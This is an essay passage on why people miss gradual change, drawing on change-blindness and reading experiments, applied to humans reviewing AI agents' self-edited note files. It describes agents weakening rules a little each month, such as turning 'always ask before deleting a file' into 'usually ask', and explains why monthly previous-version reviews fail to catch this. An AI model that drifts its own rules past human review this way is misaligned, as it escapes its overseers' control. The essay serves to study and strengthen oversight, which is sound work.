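# Why people miss gradual change in text, and what this means for reading an AI agent's notes

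## What gradual drift in a text is, and three ways a reader can miss it

Some AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps and often over many sessions, keep written notes for themselves. Suppose a person reads one agent's notes on the first of every month for a year and never finds anything wrong. The notes may still end the year very different from how they started. Gradual drift is a large total change made up of steps that each look minor. It also happens to photographs, fish stocks and the safety standards of organizations, and researchers have studied how people miss it there for much longer than they have studied agents' notes. How reliably people miss slow change is less settled than people usually claim.

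An agent needs notes because the language model inside it starts each session with no memory of the last. Agent notes are text that the agent saves in one session and loads in later ones. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, for example, describes plain files that the company's model, Claude, writes and a user can open and edit. A self-description file, loaded into every session, sets out what an agent is and how it should act. Some designs, including OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, let the agent rewrite that file as well.

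Much of the appeal of such files is that people can read them. *Is this machine playing?* (2026), whose agent kept its memory in a folder of text files, predicts that this kind of memory will stay valuable because it is "inspectable, editable". In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) counts self-descriptions among the easiest parts of an agent to oversee, since a person can read them, compare versions and restore an old one. Yet Tallam worries most about what the paper calls compositional drift, in which individually reasonable updates add up to behavior that nobody authorized. Being able to inspect a file does not guarantee that a monthly reading will catch a change in it.

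### Two questions about one text

A reader can judge whether a text is acceptable with only the present text and some idea of what would be wrong with it. To judge whether the text has changed, the reader also needs a baseline, an earlier version to compare it with.

Suppose an agent's notes contain the rule "Always ask before deleting a file", and a month later the wording is "Usually ask before deleting a file". A reader who sees only the later wording may well find it sensible, but one who knows the earlier wording has a reason to ask why the rule got weaker and whether anyone decided that it should.

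Agents are supposed to update their notes, and a file that has changed a lot for the better has not gone wrong. But checking only whether the text is acceptable today is not enough, because "acceptable" has no precise boundary, and judgments without one become unreliable when someone repeats them over a series of small changes.

Philosophers know this as the sorites paradox, after the Greek word for a heap. One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to make a heap, so it seems that a million grains are not a heap either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), the puzzle needs a series in which neighbors differ only slightly, and a word that is true of the first item and false of the last. A drifting file can meet both conditions. The first version is acceptable and the latest is not, but a reader who accepted last month's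 version has little reason to reject this month's. Philosophers disagree about where the argument goes wrong. Some hold that there is a sharp boundary nobody can locate, while others think there is no fact of the matter in the middle of the series. On either view, there is no month when the reader clearly ought to start objecting.

### Step size and total drift

Call the starting version of a text T[0] and the later versions T[1], T[2] and so on up to T[n], and let d measure how far apart two versions are. The step size at version i is d(T[i−1], T[i]), the distance from the version just before it. The total drift is d(T[0], T[n]), the distance from the starting version to the latest. A reader who compares each version with the one read last time is making a previous-version comparison and sees only step sizes. A reader who compares each version with a fixed, approved starting version is making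 a fixed-reference comparison and sees the total drift so far. *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (2026) draws the same distinction for computer programs that change by repeated edits. It records which components differ from the program's immediate parent and which differ from the original seed, and notes that the two comparisons can give conflicting results about whether things are going well.

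Suppose an agent's file contains 30 rules, and each month the agent weakens a different one. The reader objects when more than 10% of the rules have changed, which means four or more.

| Month | Changed since the previous version | Changed since the starting version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 30 (3.3%) | 1 of 30 (3.3%) |
| 3 | 1 of 30 (3.3%) | 3 of 30 (10.0%) |
| 4 | 1 of 30 (3.3%) | 4 of 30 (13.3%) |
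| 12 | 1 of 30 (3.3%) | 12 of 30 (40.0%) |

A reader who compares each month's version with the previous one sees a 3.3% change every time and never objects, although the agent has weakened 12 of the 30 rules by the end of the year. If the same reader, with the same tolerance, compared each version with the starting one, they would object in month 4.

The reader finds every altered rule in every month, so the failure comes entirely from the choice of baseline. Reading more often doesn't help, because it divides the drift into smaller changes, each of which the reader accepts. If the reader came back only every four months and compared the text with the version from the last visit, each comparison would show a difference of 13.3%, and the reader would object at the first one.

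The drift in the example could also be faster. With a tolerance of 10% against the previous version, the agent could weaken three rules a month, and so the entire file in ten months, without an objection. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, derives a similar bound for agents that modify themselves. While the reference stays fixed, every accepted version stays within a single tolerance of it. Once someone replaces the reference, the permitted loss against the original becomes the current tolerance plus the tolerances used in all the replacements so far. Comparing each version with the previous one replaces the reference at every reading. Lonkar's theorem is about scores on chosen abilities, not wording, and Lonkar has not tested the scheme on a real agent, but the tolerances add up in the same way.

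Lev, Borovoi and colleagues (2026), in *A victim of its own progress*, describe a medical version of the problem called "bio-creep", which can occur in trials that test only whether a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. If drug B passes against drug A, and drug C then passes against drug B, small losses can build up without any trial revealing them. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* illustrates this with four successive treatments that are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original standard, each only ten points worse than the one before.

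Small steps do not always add up to a large change. By any ordinary measure of distance, the total drift is at most the sum of the steps, and it can be much smaller because later edits may undo earlier ones or keep changing the same few lines. The 30-rule file reaches the maximum only because each month the agent changes a rule it has not changed before, and it never restores an old one.

Real documents differ in how far they drift. Jin, Wang and Nie (2026), in *Automated Modernization of Machine Learning Engineering Notebooks for Reproducibility*, used a language model to repair old code notebooks through repeated fixes, and measured similarity on a scale where 1.0 means identical. The median similarity to the previous version was close to 1.0, while similarity to the original fell from about 0.7 to about 0.43 by the sixteenth fix. This resembles the example, but a minority of the fixes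 were large, and a reader comparing neighboring versions could have caught those. *Exploring Semantic Stability Across Reviews in the Linux Kernel* (2026) found little drift in patches as they went through rounds of review. Average similarity was above 0.99 between consecutive versions and still 0.990 between the first and last.

Everything here depends on d, and any choice of d gives some kinds of change more weight than others. Counting changed rules gives a corrected spelling the same weight as a deleted safeguard. It also fails if the agent weakens the same rule every month, from "always ask" to "usually ask" to "ask when unsure" to "you may ask". The count then stays at 1 of 30 under either comparison, while the rule loses nearly all its force. Words such as "always", "usually" and "may" are qualifiers, which set how strong or broad a rule or claim is. Changing them would add little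 to a count of changed letters.

### Three ways to miss drift

In the simplest case, a reader misses drift because the change never draws their attention. For example, "usually" has replaced "always", and the reader passes over it. Psychologists use the term change blindness for failing to notice a change that is easy to see once pointed out. In slow change blindness, people miss the change because it happens slowly, with no interruption to hide it. Readers also often understand a text only in the detail their present purpose needs, which is called good-enough reading. Someone checking that the notes contain a rule about deleting files will find one whether it says "always" or "usually".

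A reader can also pay close attention and still miss the drift because they have lost the baseline. They see "usually", understand it and could repeat it an hour later, but don't know that the word was once "always". They may have forgotten the old wording, or they may have taken over the job from someone else and started from the version they found. Their sense of what is normal may also have moved along with the text, which ecologists call a shifting baseline.

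A thought experiment by the philosopher Warren Quinn shows how far this could go. A person wears a device that delivers a continuous electric current, set by a dial numbered from 0 to 1,000. Once a week the wearer can receive $10,000 for turning the dial up one notch, but can never turn it back. Quinn supposes that no two neighboring notches feel different, yet the pain at the top is so bad that the wearer would give back all the money to return to zero. Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, reply that at least one step must feel different, because if notch 0 is painless and each notch feels exactly like the one before, notch 1,000 is painless too. But they allow that the wearer's memory of the earlier feeling could shift toward the later one, so that any two neighboring notches seem alike in memory even though they felt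 different. A reader can make the same error when comparing this month's notes with a memory of last month's, but not when both texts are on the screen.

In the third case, the reader sees the change, knows what the text used to say, and accepts it. Perhaps the agent had been asking permission too often, and "usually" seemed like a sensible fix. This closely matches Voorhoeve and Binmore's account of a revised version of the dial story, in which the wearer grants that each notch may hurt slightly more. When comparing adjacent notches, the wearer treats the two levels of pain as similar enough to ignore and chooses based on the money, even though the difference in pain between the first notch and the last outweighs everything else. Sociologists call it the normalization of deviance when a whole group comes to treat a known departure from its own standard as acceptable.

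A reader can approve twelve small changes and end up with a version they would have refused on the first day. This counts as missing the drift, even though the reader knew about every step. If they would have approved the twelfth version on the first day, nothing has gone wrong, because the file changed with their consent.

These failures can occur together. The reader of the 30-rule file notices every change, but the baseline moves every month and each change falls within the reader's 10% tolerance. All three failures look the same to an observer because the reader doesn't object. The observer can tell them apart by showing the reader the old and new versions side by side. A reader whose attention failed is surprised that the new word is there. One who lost the baseline knew the word was there but not that it was new, and one who accepted the change can usually explain why.

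### Hits, misses and false alarms

Claims that people miss drift tend to be based on a count of how many noticed it, which can mislead. Signal detection theory, which Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) outline in *Beyond detection rate*, has terms that help explain why. Reporting a real change is a hit, and failing to report it is a miss. Reporting a change where there is none is a false alarm, and reporting nothing in that case is a correct rejection. The detection rate is the share of real changes that the reader reports.

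A reader who reports a change in every text has a detection rate of 100% but hasn't distinguished changed texts from unchanged ones. Interpreting a detection rate therefore requires the false-alarm rate, the share of unchanged texts in which the reader reports a change. Together, the two rates separate sensitivity, which is how well the reader can tell changed texts from unchanged ones, from the criterion, which is how much evidence the reader needs before reporting a change. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* gives the usual measure of sensitivity as z(H) − z(F), where H is the detection rate, also called the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve.

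Suppose Ann reports a change in 80% of the changed files and 20% of the unchanged ones, while Ben reports one in 50% and 5%. Ann's detection rate is much higher, but their sensitivities are about 1.7 and 1.6, so they are almost equally good at telling changed files from unchanged ones. Ben just needs more evidence before he reports a change. A reader's criterion can also shift with the consequences of objecting. If a reader's last few objections each took an afternoon to investigate and came to nothing, the reader will probably want more evidence next time. Their detection rate will then fall, even though they can tell the files apart as well as before.

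Skinner and Giesbrecht add that when false alarms are already close to zero, we cannot tell from a falling detection rate whether the reader has become less sensitive or adopted a stricter criterion. The same problem applies to someone who reads an agent's notes for a year and never objects, because they have no false alarms and no hits.

A reader's score also depends on the baseline. The reader of the 30-rule file raised no objection in any of the twelve months. If the reader was meant to detect changes of more than 10% since the previous version, there were none, so all twelve months count as correct rejections. If the change is measured from the starting version instead, the first three months are correct rejections and the last nine are misses.

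## Photographs that change slowly while people watch

People can look straight at a photograph, try hard to find what is changing, and still miss a large change. Researchers first produced this effect by hiding the change behind a brief interruption. People can miss a slow change even without an interruption, because of how they notice sudden changes.

### What a blank screen hides

In the flicker experiment, a screen shows a photograph for about a quarter of a second, goes blank for less than a tenth of a second, and then shows the same photograph with one thing altered. The two versions alternate until the viewer finds the difference. *Change blindness to gradual changes in facial expressions* (David, Laloyaux and colleagues, 2006) reports that this can take hundreds of rounds in some conditions. Without the blank, almost everyone sees the change at once.

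The "mudsplash" experiment suggests that the blank doesn't have to wipe out the viewer's memory of the first picture to hide a change. In this experiment, the photograph stays on the screen, and as part of it changes, a few shapes flash up elsewhere in it, like mud hitting a windshield. The shapes never cover the change, so a viewer who knows where to look can see it happen. Other viewers often miss it, although they find it in fewer rounds than they do with a blank.

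Rensink (2002), in *Change Detection*, explains both results through attention. People see a change only if they are attending to the thing that changes, and they can monitor only about four or five things at once. A change in a picture normally draws attention because it produces a small burst of motion at one spot. A blank makes the whole picture flash, and mudsplashes add competing flashes, so that burst no longer stands out. The viewer then has to search the picture a few items at a time.

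If Rensink is right, a burst of motion could also fail to draw attention because it is too weak. A slow enough change should then go unnoticed even when nothing covers it or competes with it.

### Twelve seconds with nothing in the way

In *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000) showed viewers photographs that dissolved from one version into another over 12 seconds. In one experiment an object faded into or out of the scene, and in another an object or region changed color. Viewers searched for the change and at the end clicked where they thought it had happened.

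A second group saw the same pairs of photographs, with the original shown for 11.25 seconds, then a gray screen for a quarter of a second, then the altered version. A third group saw no change and guessed what the experimenters might have altered. These groups had 11 to 13 people each. The experimenters showed nine other people every pair as an instant swap, with no gray screen, to check that the changes were large enough to see.

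| Share of changes located | Instant swap | Across a blank | Gradual | Guessing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object added or removed | 97% | 57.4% | 64.3% | 16.1% |
| Color changed | 92% | 41% | 31% | 20% |

The viewers who missed the gradual changes had the picture in front of them the whole time, and anyone who attended to the right spot could see it changing. This differs from failing to see grass grow, which happens too slowly to see even if you stare at it.

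The evidence is less clear on whether changes are harder to spot in a dissolve than across a blank. When objects were added or removed, the dissolve was easier, but the difference was not statistically significant. Simons and colleagues suspected that half-faded objects gave some of the changes away, because a partly transparent chimney looks wrong in a photograph. Color changes have no such stage, since every shade along the way is plausible. For these, the dissolve was harder, but the difference was only just statistically significant. If dissolves and blanks were equally hard, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty.

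Every picture in the main test changed, so there were no unchanged pictures on which to count false alarms. The guessing group's results partly make up for this. If viewers who saw no change clicked as accurately as that group, the true detection rates for color would be about 14% for gradual changes and 26% for changes across a blank, rather than the published 31% and 41%. Lucky clicks would account for the difference.

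David and colleagues found a much wider gap between dissolves and blanks. They showed photographs of three actors in which either one actor's expression or an object's color changed over 12 seconds. Twenty people watched the gradual versions, and only 15% noticed a change of expression on a given trial, even though they knew to look for a gradual change. Another twenty saw the changes across a blank and noticed about three times as many. With instant swaps, the figure was 81% to 85%. People mentioned the faces when David and colleagues asked them to describe the scenes, so the viewers were missing changes to a prominent part of the picture.

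Simons and colleagues suggest that an interruption helps because it changes what viewers try to do, though they call this explanation speculative. People watching a continuous picture expect any change to catch their eye, so they don't memorize anything. People who know that a blank is coming know they will have to remember the first picture. One participant in a pilot study seems to have worked this out. Partway through, she began studying the colors at the start of each movie and then closing her eyes until the end. Simons and colleagues don't report how well she did.

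They also raise step size as another possible explanation. A viewer who glances at the same spot just before and just after the blank sees the whole change. During a dissolve, two glances equally close together would show only a small part of it. A reader who compares each month's notes with the previous month's has the same problem, but over months instead of 12 seconds.

### Does the size of the change matter?

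In both experiments by Simons and colleagues, the altered area ranged from well under 1% of the picture to about 12%, but its size did not predict whether people found the change. The distance between the old and new colors didn't reliably predict this either. Taken at face value, these results would mean drift could go very far without becoming easier to notice.

A larger experiment gives a reason to doubt that. In *A novel, semi-automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli* (2024), Frey, Koenig and colleagues showed each of 923 people one 20-second cartoon in which a large central area, such as a car or a floor, changed color over 16 seconds. Each cartoon also contained one to three quick changes, each lasting one second. People reported 12% of the slow changes and 44% of the quick ones. Almost nobody noticed yellow turning into orange, but about a quarter noticed blue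 turning into yellow. When the researchers sped up the yellow-to-orange change in three of the pictures, nearly 80% of people saw it.

People noticed larger color changes more often, though most missed even the largest. The size of the change may not have been the cause, because all the slow changes took 16 seconds, so larger changes were also faster. Some of the larger changes also passed through another color with its own name. Purple turning to orange looked pink for a few moments, and people who reported that change often mentioned pink.

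The quick changes might have drawn attention away from the slow ones, so Frey and colleagues ran a version without them. Fifty-eight people watched three cartoons each and reported 4 of the 174 slow changes. Experience didn't seem to help, though the evidence is weak. Across this version and two others in which people watched five cartoons in a row, only eight people noticed any slow change, and none of them noticed a second. These viewers knew only that something might change. People who know to look for a slow change of color may do better, as the 31% in the earlier experiment suggests.

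### A memory that follows the picture

Attention explains why viewers don't see the car change color, but not why they fail to remember, when they see an orange car at the end, that it used to be yellow.

In *Sustained change blindness to incremental scene rotation*, Hollingworth and Henderson (2004) showed people a scene and rotated the viewpoint one degree at a time, with a 1.5-second blank between views. People pressed a button when they noticed a change. Half of them had still noticed nothing after 48 degrees. But when the scene jumped straight back to the first view, people who had missed the rotation reliably noticed the jump.

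Their memory of the scene had changed along with the scene. By the end, they mistook the rotated view for the original and saw the true original as changed. In the terms used for notes, they had lost the baseline within minutes while watching for changes.

The task in *Action blindness in response to gradual changes* (Berberian, Chambaron-Ginhac and Cleeremans, 2010) is even closer to reading a file, putting it away and reading it again. Participants studied a pattern of 12 dots for five seconds, then rebuilt it from memory with a mouse. They did this 16 times. For one group of 15 students, the pattern turned by two degrees each time, or 30 degrees in all, although the experimenters had told them it would stay the same. Eleven of the 15 noticed no change. When asked which of five patterns they had seen, each of the eleven chose only one, with high confidence, although three of the five had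 appeared in the experiment. Three students chose the first pattern they had seen, four the middle one and four the last.

Even so, the patterns this group rebuilt turned by about 23 degrees over the experiment, and people who had noticed a change turned theirs no more than those who hadn't. A person can evidently pick up a gradual change well enough to reproduce it and still deny that it happened.

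Another 15 students were told beforehand that a different pattern would appear each time, and all 15 reported a change. The experiment can't establish that the warning made them notice it, because someone who has been told that the patterns differ can say so without having seen it. Seven of these 15 later picked out only one of the three patterns they had been shown, much like the students who noticed nothing. To measure the effect of the warning, Berberian and colleagues would have needed to count false alarms in a group that expected changes and got none.

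In *Memory representations during slow change blindness*, Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024) tested what people's memory contains by the end of a slow change. They covered the slowly changing cartoon as soon as it ended, then showed a comparison picture. People had to say whether an area of this picture matched what had been there just before the cover appeared. For some people the cover was plain gray, which leaves very short-lived visual memory intact, and for others it was a busy cartoon, which overwrites that memory.

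After the gray cover, people accepted the final color more often than the starting color, so they briefly had a fairly precise memory of the latest color. After the busy cover, they accepted the starting, middle and final colors about equally often, and a very different color less often. They remembered only something like "yellowish or orange". In a further test, the area never changed color, and after the busy cover people accepted the real color and a similar one that had never appeared about equally often.

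Frey and colleagues conclude that people might have missed the change even if they had compared these memories, because the precise one fades too quickly and the lasting one is too vague. They predict that people should notice a slow change between colors different enough to distinguish even from the vague memory. But about three quarters of viewers in their own earlier experiment missed blue turning into yellow, which makes that prediction doubtful. Some people may remember enough to detect the change but never compare that memory with what they see.

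### How well people expect to do

People don't expect to miss changes like these. In a 2000 study, Levin and colleagues described changes that viewers very rarely detect, and most people said they would notice them. Psychologists call this overconfidence "change blindness blindness". Later experiments found it even when a long delay separated the two views, so people seem to overrate what they will remember as well as how reliably movement will catch their eye.

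People also misjudge what helps them notice changes. In *Change blindness blindness*, participants missed more changes when they weren't looking for them than when they were, and the difference was greatest in complex scenes. But they predicted that they would do equally well either way. Someone who reads an agent's notes to find out what it has been doing may likewise assume that they will notice any change in its rules. A reader who assumes this has little reason to set aside time to look for changes, or to keep last month's copy.

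### From a picture to a page

A monthly reader of notes can't experience slow change blindness in the strict sense, because a month-long interruption separates one reading from the next. Rensink distinguishes seeing a change in progress from noticing that something has changed since an earlier look. The dissolves test the first. The agent edits its notes while the reader is away, so the reader can only notice a change afterwards, by relying on memory. We can therefore learn little about notes from the 31% and 15% for gradual changes.

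The blank-screen condition is a closer match to reading notes, and its results appear discouraging. Viewers had more than 11 seconds with the first picture, knew a change was coming, and waited only a quarter of a second to see the changed picture, yet they failed to locate 59% of the color changes. A reader of notes waits a month and may not be looking for changes.

But reading text differs from viewing a photograph in ways that could make changes easier to notice. A photograph shows everything at once, and a viewer who can monitor only a few parts of it may never attend to the one that changes. A reader takes sentences in order and attends to most of them at least briefly. Words are also easier to repeat to oneself than a shade of orange. And a color can change through many steps too small to see, while "always" becomes "usually" in a single step. Experiments in which people look for changed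 words in text can test how much these differences help.

In photographs, people found 92% of color changes when they were instant and 31% when they were slow. Much of that difference comes from the burst of motion that an instant swap produces. A reader who opens a page after it has been edited sees no such motion. If an agent rewrites half its rules overnight, the reader will notice the next morning only by remembering enough of the old rules, or because something in the new ones looks wrong. The size of the difference in photographs is therefore a poor guide to how much easier a sudden rewrite of a text would be to catch than a gradual one.

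The experiments with gaps between views are more useful here, because the gaps remove the burst of motion from both large and small changes. When Berberian and colleagues later showed students the first pattern followed by the last, all those who had missed the gradual 30-degree turn noticed the difference. But the experimenters had already asked them about changes, which may have made them more alert. Alertness is a less likely explanation for Hollingworth and Henderson's result, since their viewers were watching for changes from the beginning. They missed a long series of small turns but noticed one large turn back, with only a blank between the views. This supports the idea that small steps can hide a large total change even when viewers have to rely on memory. But the result concerns the angle of a scene over a few minutes, so it can't be used to estimate how often people would notice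 changes in notes.

If this does carry over to text, readers may object when someone repairs a drifted file. Suppose a rule has drifted from "always ask" to "ask when unsure", and a reader has grown used to the new wording over several months. If a colleague restores "always ask", the reader may well notice that change, despite having missed the drift, and object to the original rule because it seems new and strange.

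Plausibility also matters in both settings. Simons and colleagues chose their pictures so that the altered version looked as natural as the original, and nobody could tell from one picture alone whether it had been edited, except while an object was half faded. A file can go through a similar stage if the agent weakens a rule in one place but leaves the strict version in another. A careful reader could catch that contradiction without remembering earlier months, but only until the agent removes it.

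Rensink treats finding the difference between two pictures side by side as a separate task, because it doesn't depend on remembering an earlier view. Viewers of a dissolve couldn't compare the pictures this way because the first one was gone, but a reader of notes can compare two versions if someone has kept the old one.

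## Readers asked to find one changed word

People read selectively, so they can miss a changed word when it doesn't affect the parts of the text they remember. A changed word may still be easier to notice than a changed color in a photograph.

### What readers keep from a sentence

When psychologists ask how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson reported this "Moses illusion" in 1981, using four trick questions. They counted a miss only if the person later showed they knew the right answer. Buttner (2002) reports an average miss rate of 52.3% in a table of such experiments.

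*Depth of Processing and Semantic Anomalies* (Bohan, 2007) describes a version of the test in which 81% of people missed that the question named Moses instead of Noah, even though they read it aloud. Warning people to expect errors doesn't solve the problem either. But almost everyone notices if the question names Nixon, who has much less in common with Noah than Moses does.

People also miss a wrong word more often when it suits the situation. Barton and Sanford told people about a plane crash on the border between France and Spain, and asked where the survivors should be buried. Only 33% noticed that survivors aren't buried, compared with 80% when the story was about a bicycle crash. In another comparison, 66% noticed the problem with "survivors", but 23% did when the text said "surviving dead", which contradicts itself. Their explanation is that "dead" fits a plane crash so well that readers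 don't examine the rest of the phrase. Someone reading an agent's rules might miss a qualifier in the same way if the rest of the rule is what they expect.

These readers still had their baseline, since they knew about Noah and knew what a survivor is, but they didn't check the word on the page against it closely enough. This is good-enough reading, because a person only needs to recognize the story of the ark to answer "two", and "Moses" is close enough for that.

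People also forget wording quickly. In a 1967 experiment, 96 people listened to recorded passages and then judged whether a test sentence was identical to one they had heard. When tested immediately, they were good at recognizing every kind of change. After another 80 syllables of the passage, only a few sentences, they still did well on changes of meaning but were close to chance on changes of form, such as active to passive.

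So a reader might soon be unable to tell whether a rule said "always ask" or "ask every time", but this hardly matters because the two mean the same thing. Replacing "always" with "usually" changes the meaning, so the 1967 result gives some reason to expect people to notice. Whether they do depends on how precisely they understood the rule when they first read it.

### Cider, beer and music

Sturt, Sanford and colleagues (2004), in *Linguistic focus and good-enough representations*, tested how precisely readers represent a text by changing single words. A person reads a short text, the screen goes blank for half a second, and the text comes back, perhaps with one word changed. The person then has to say what changed, if anything. The method comes from change blindness experiments with photographs.

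Their first experiment had 40 participants and 28 texts. One text described a group of friends at a pub. Some participants read "What Jamie really liked was the cider, apparently", and others read "It was Jamie who really liked the cider, apparently". Both sentences report the same fact, but the first singles out the cider and the second singles out Jamie. Linguists call the part a sentence singles out its focus. When participants saw the text again, "cider" had become either "beer" or "music".

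People missed the change to "beer" more often when the focus was on Jamie. They usually noticed the change to "music", and the focus made no difference. Sturt and colleagues suggest that people store an unfocused word in less detail. Someone thinking about Jamie may remember only that he liked some kind of drink, so they may miss a change to "beer" but still notice a change to "music". Frey and colleagues found a similarly vague memory for slowly changing colors.

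The second experiment, with 24 participants and 24 texts, kept the sentence the same and varied the one before it. Everyone read "In fact, the man with the hat was arrested". The previous sentence had led some people to wonder which man got into trouble, and others to wonder only what was going on that night. "Hat" then became "cap" or "dog". The results followed the same pattern, so how precisely people remembered the hat depended on the question they had in mind when they read about it.

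Every text in these comparisons contained a change, so there were no matching unchanged texts on which to count false alarms. Focus might therefore have made people more willing to report a change without making them better at detecting one. The results for "music" count against this, but only weakly, because if people were already finding nearly all the unrelated changes, focus could have increased detection only slightly.

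A later experiment with 32 students at the University of Glasgow dealt with this problem by leaving half the texts unchanged. In one text, someone hoped that "the seat by the exit" would have a good view, and "exit" became "door". The sentence before it was about either which seat to take or the theater's new layout. In the main comparison, every changed word became a related word.

| | Changes reported | False alarms |
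|---|---|---|
| Word in focus | 77.6% | 15.6% |
| Word not in focus | 65.6% | 20.8% |

These averages correspond to sensitivities, calculated as z(H) − z(F), of about 1.8 for focused words and 1.2 for unfocused ones. Focus therefore made the students better at telling changed texts from unchanged ones. Even without focus, they reported about two thirds of the changes, which suggests that people can notice small changes in text, at least when they are looking for them and have just read the original.

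### Looking at a word without noticing it

The Glasgow researchers also tracked the students' eyes. On the first reading, the students looked at the critical word for about 0.35 seconds, whether or not it was in focus. Skimming the original word therefore doesn't explain why they missed the unfocused changes. The researchers concluded that focus gives people a more precise memory without extra effort. That remains in dispute because some experiments have found that people read focused words more slowly and others that they read them faster, as Lowder and Gordon (2015) point out in *Focus Takes Time*.

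On the second reading, the students spent longer on a focused word if it had changed, but a change made no reliable difference for unfocused words. In a separate analysis of 19 students, they spent longer around changed words even when they then reported no change. They seem to have registered the changes without becoming aware of them, although this analysis rests on few trials.

Huang and Staub (2021) found no such sign when people missed errors in single sentences. Their review, *Why do readers fail to notice word transpositions, omissions, and repetitions*, covers experiments in which people read a sentence and then said whether anything was wrong with it.

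| Error in the sentence | Share of errors noticed |
|---|---|
| "the" repeated | 46% |
| "the" left out | 67% |
| Two neighboring words swapped | About 86% |
| A noun repeated | About 90% |

Readers can look at every word and still miss an error. Even when people looked directly at both copies of a repeated "the", they noticed the repetition only 66% of the time. When they missed it, their eyes moved as they would over a correct sentence. These readers had no earlier version to compare with, so this finding doesn't directly contradict the Glasgow result.

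Huang and Staub favor the explanation that readers work out what the writer probably meant. A second "the" is almost certainly a slip, so people read the sentence as if it weren't there. They also do this when a sentence means something strange. Bohan's example is "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored", which literally means that all head injuries should be ignored, but people often paraphrase it as advice to take even trivial injuries seriously.

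People are less likely to read a strange sentence as the sensible one they expect when they have seen many other strange sentences in the same experiment. If this also applies to notes, a long run of sensible notes could make a reader more likely to misread a bad rule as a sensible one. The reader's trust would be reasonable given the agent's record, but it would make the first bad rule harder to notice.

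People would probably miss a changed qualifier less often than a repeated "the", since repeating "the" doesn't affect what a sentence means. Pronouns are a better comparison because they are short but do affect the meaning. In an experiment that Bohan describes, Koh and colleagues changed "they" to "he" or "she" in stories about two people. Readers noticed 44% of these changes when it mattered whether one person or both had done something, such as enjoying the food, and 38.7% when it hardly mattered, as with asking for a table.

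Familiarity may also make changes harder to find. The Glasgow students took about 6.5 seconds to read a text the first time and 4.9 seconds the second, even though they knew that a word might have changed. In an earlier rereading experiment, Raney and Rayner replaced some words with synonyms without asking people to look for changes, and the participants reported that they had not noticed any. A synonym changes the meaning less than a weakened rule does, but these participants were reading more like someone who opens an agent's notes just to find out what it has been doing.

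Some readers may be much better than others at finding a changed word. In *Eye Movements and Display Change Detection During Reading*, Slattery, Angele and Rayner studied a task in which a computer replaces a word while the reader's eyes are moving toward it. Most people don't notice the replacements, but a few detect many of them. The task measures awareness of a change on the screen more than memory for a text, so the people who do well at it may not be the best at checking notes.

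### When readers notice almost everything

In some experiments of this kind, people miss few changes. In *Change detection*, Kennette and colleagues (2010) gave people pairs of sentences whose subject could change, for example from "flower" to "plant", "rose" or "prince". People who read both sentences in the same language noticed nearly all the changes, whether or not the new word was related to the old one.

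These readers may have done better because they had only a sentence to remember, while Sturt and colleagues' participants had a short passage. The changed word was also always the subject, so they could have learned where to look. Either would have made it easier to remember the exact word until the second sentence appeared.

Kennette and colleagues also tested bilingual people, who read the first sentence in English and the second in French. They noticed more changes when the word was in focus and when the new word was unrelated, much as in Sturt and colleagues' experiments. Because every word was different, the bilingual readers had to compare meanings instead of exact words. Someone returning to a file after a month may have to do the same, since they will probably have forgotten most of the wording. But coping with a second language could also account for some of the difference.

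Emphasizing a word can help people notice that it has changed or is wrong. Sanford, Sanford and colleagues (2006), in *Shallow processing and attention capture in written and spoken discourse*, found that people detected more changes to words in italics. Bohan reports similar results for the Moses illusion. When "Moses" was in underlined capitals, people noticed the error 86.5% of the time, compared with 68.3% when the emphasis was on another word. With the phrasing "It was Moses who", they noticed it 90.8% of the time, compared with 65.9% when the sentence singled out the animals.

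Writing "ALWAYS ask before deleting a file" might therefore help a reader remember how strict the rule is. It would help less if the agent later replaced the phrase with a lowercase "usually ask" and the reader had forgotten the capitals.

### From "always" to "usually"

None of these experiments changed a qualifier in a rule, so we can only infer how they apply to agents' notes. "Usually" and "always" both say how often to do something, so they are related in roughly the way "beer" and "cider" are. A person checking whether the notes contain a rule about asking before deleting files will probably be thinking about the files and the asking, not about how often the agent must ask. If so, they should miss a change from "always" to "usually" more often than a change from "always" to "never".

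They should also do better if they open the file wondering how strict its rules are. In the second experiment by Sturt and colleagues, which supports this prediction, the question raised beforehand affected how precisely people remembered an identical sentence. The prediction could still be wrong, because "always" is emphatic and may be in focus at the start of a rule whatever the reader was wondering. An experiment that changed qualifiers in realistic rules could settle this fairly easily.

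The Glasgow figures give a sense of how useful such a reader would be. Suppose an agent has changed one of the 30 rules in its file, and a person judges each rule as accurately as the students judged texts with unfocused words. They would flag the changed rule about two times in three, but they would also flag about six of the 29 unchanged rules. Someone who had to investigate seven flagged rules every month would probably start to require more evidence before flagging one. If they required enough to reduce the false alarms to one per reading, they would catch the changed rule only about 27% of the time, assuming that their sensitivity stays at 1.2 and the bell-curve model holds.

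If the agent changed a different rule each month for a year, that person would catch about three of the twelve changes and raise about twelve false alarms. Their chance of catching at least one real change would be about 98% if the months were independent. These figures suggest that a careful reader would notice something during the year but would struggle to tell which suspicions were worth pursuing.

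Someone reading an agent's notes would probably do worse than the students, who had seen the original half a second earlier. The longest delay in the 1967 experiment was only 160 syllables. In another memory experiment, people were worse at telling original sentences from altered ones if they had read a related sentence in between rather than an unrelated one. Someone who works with an agent reads related sentences all month, including its messages and its other notes. We can't tell from these experiments how much worse people would do after a month of that.

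These experiments also test one change at a time, while gradual drift involves many. Suppose a note reads "Jamie liked the cider" in January, and monthly edits change "cider" to "beer", then "bar", then "band", and finally "music" in May. Each word is related to the one before, so a reader who compares each version only with the previous one never sees the kind of unrelated change that people usually notice. Comparing May's version with January's would show that "music" had replaced "cider". The experiments don't test whether people would miss the whole series, or a similar series that turns the rule "always ask" into "you may ask".

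## Fish stocks, garden birds and weather: how people's idea of normal moves

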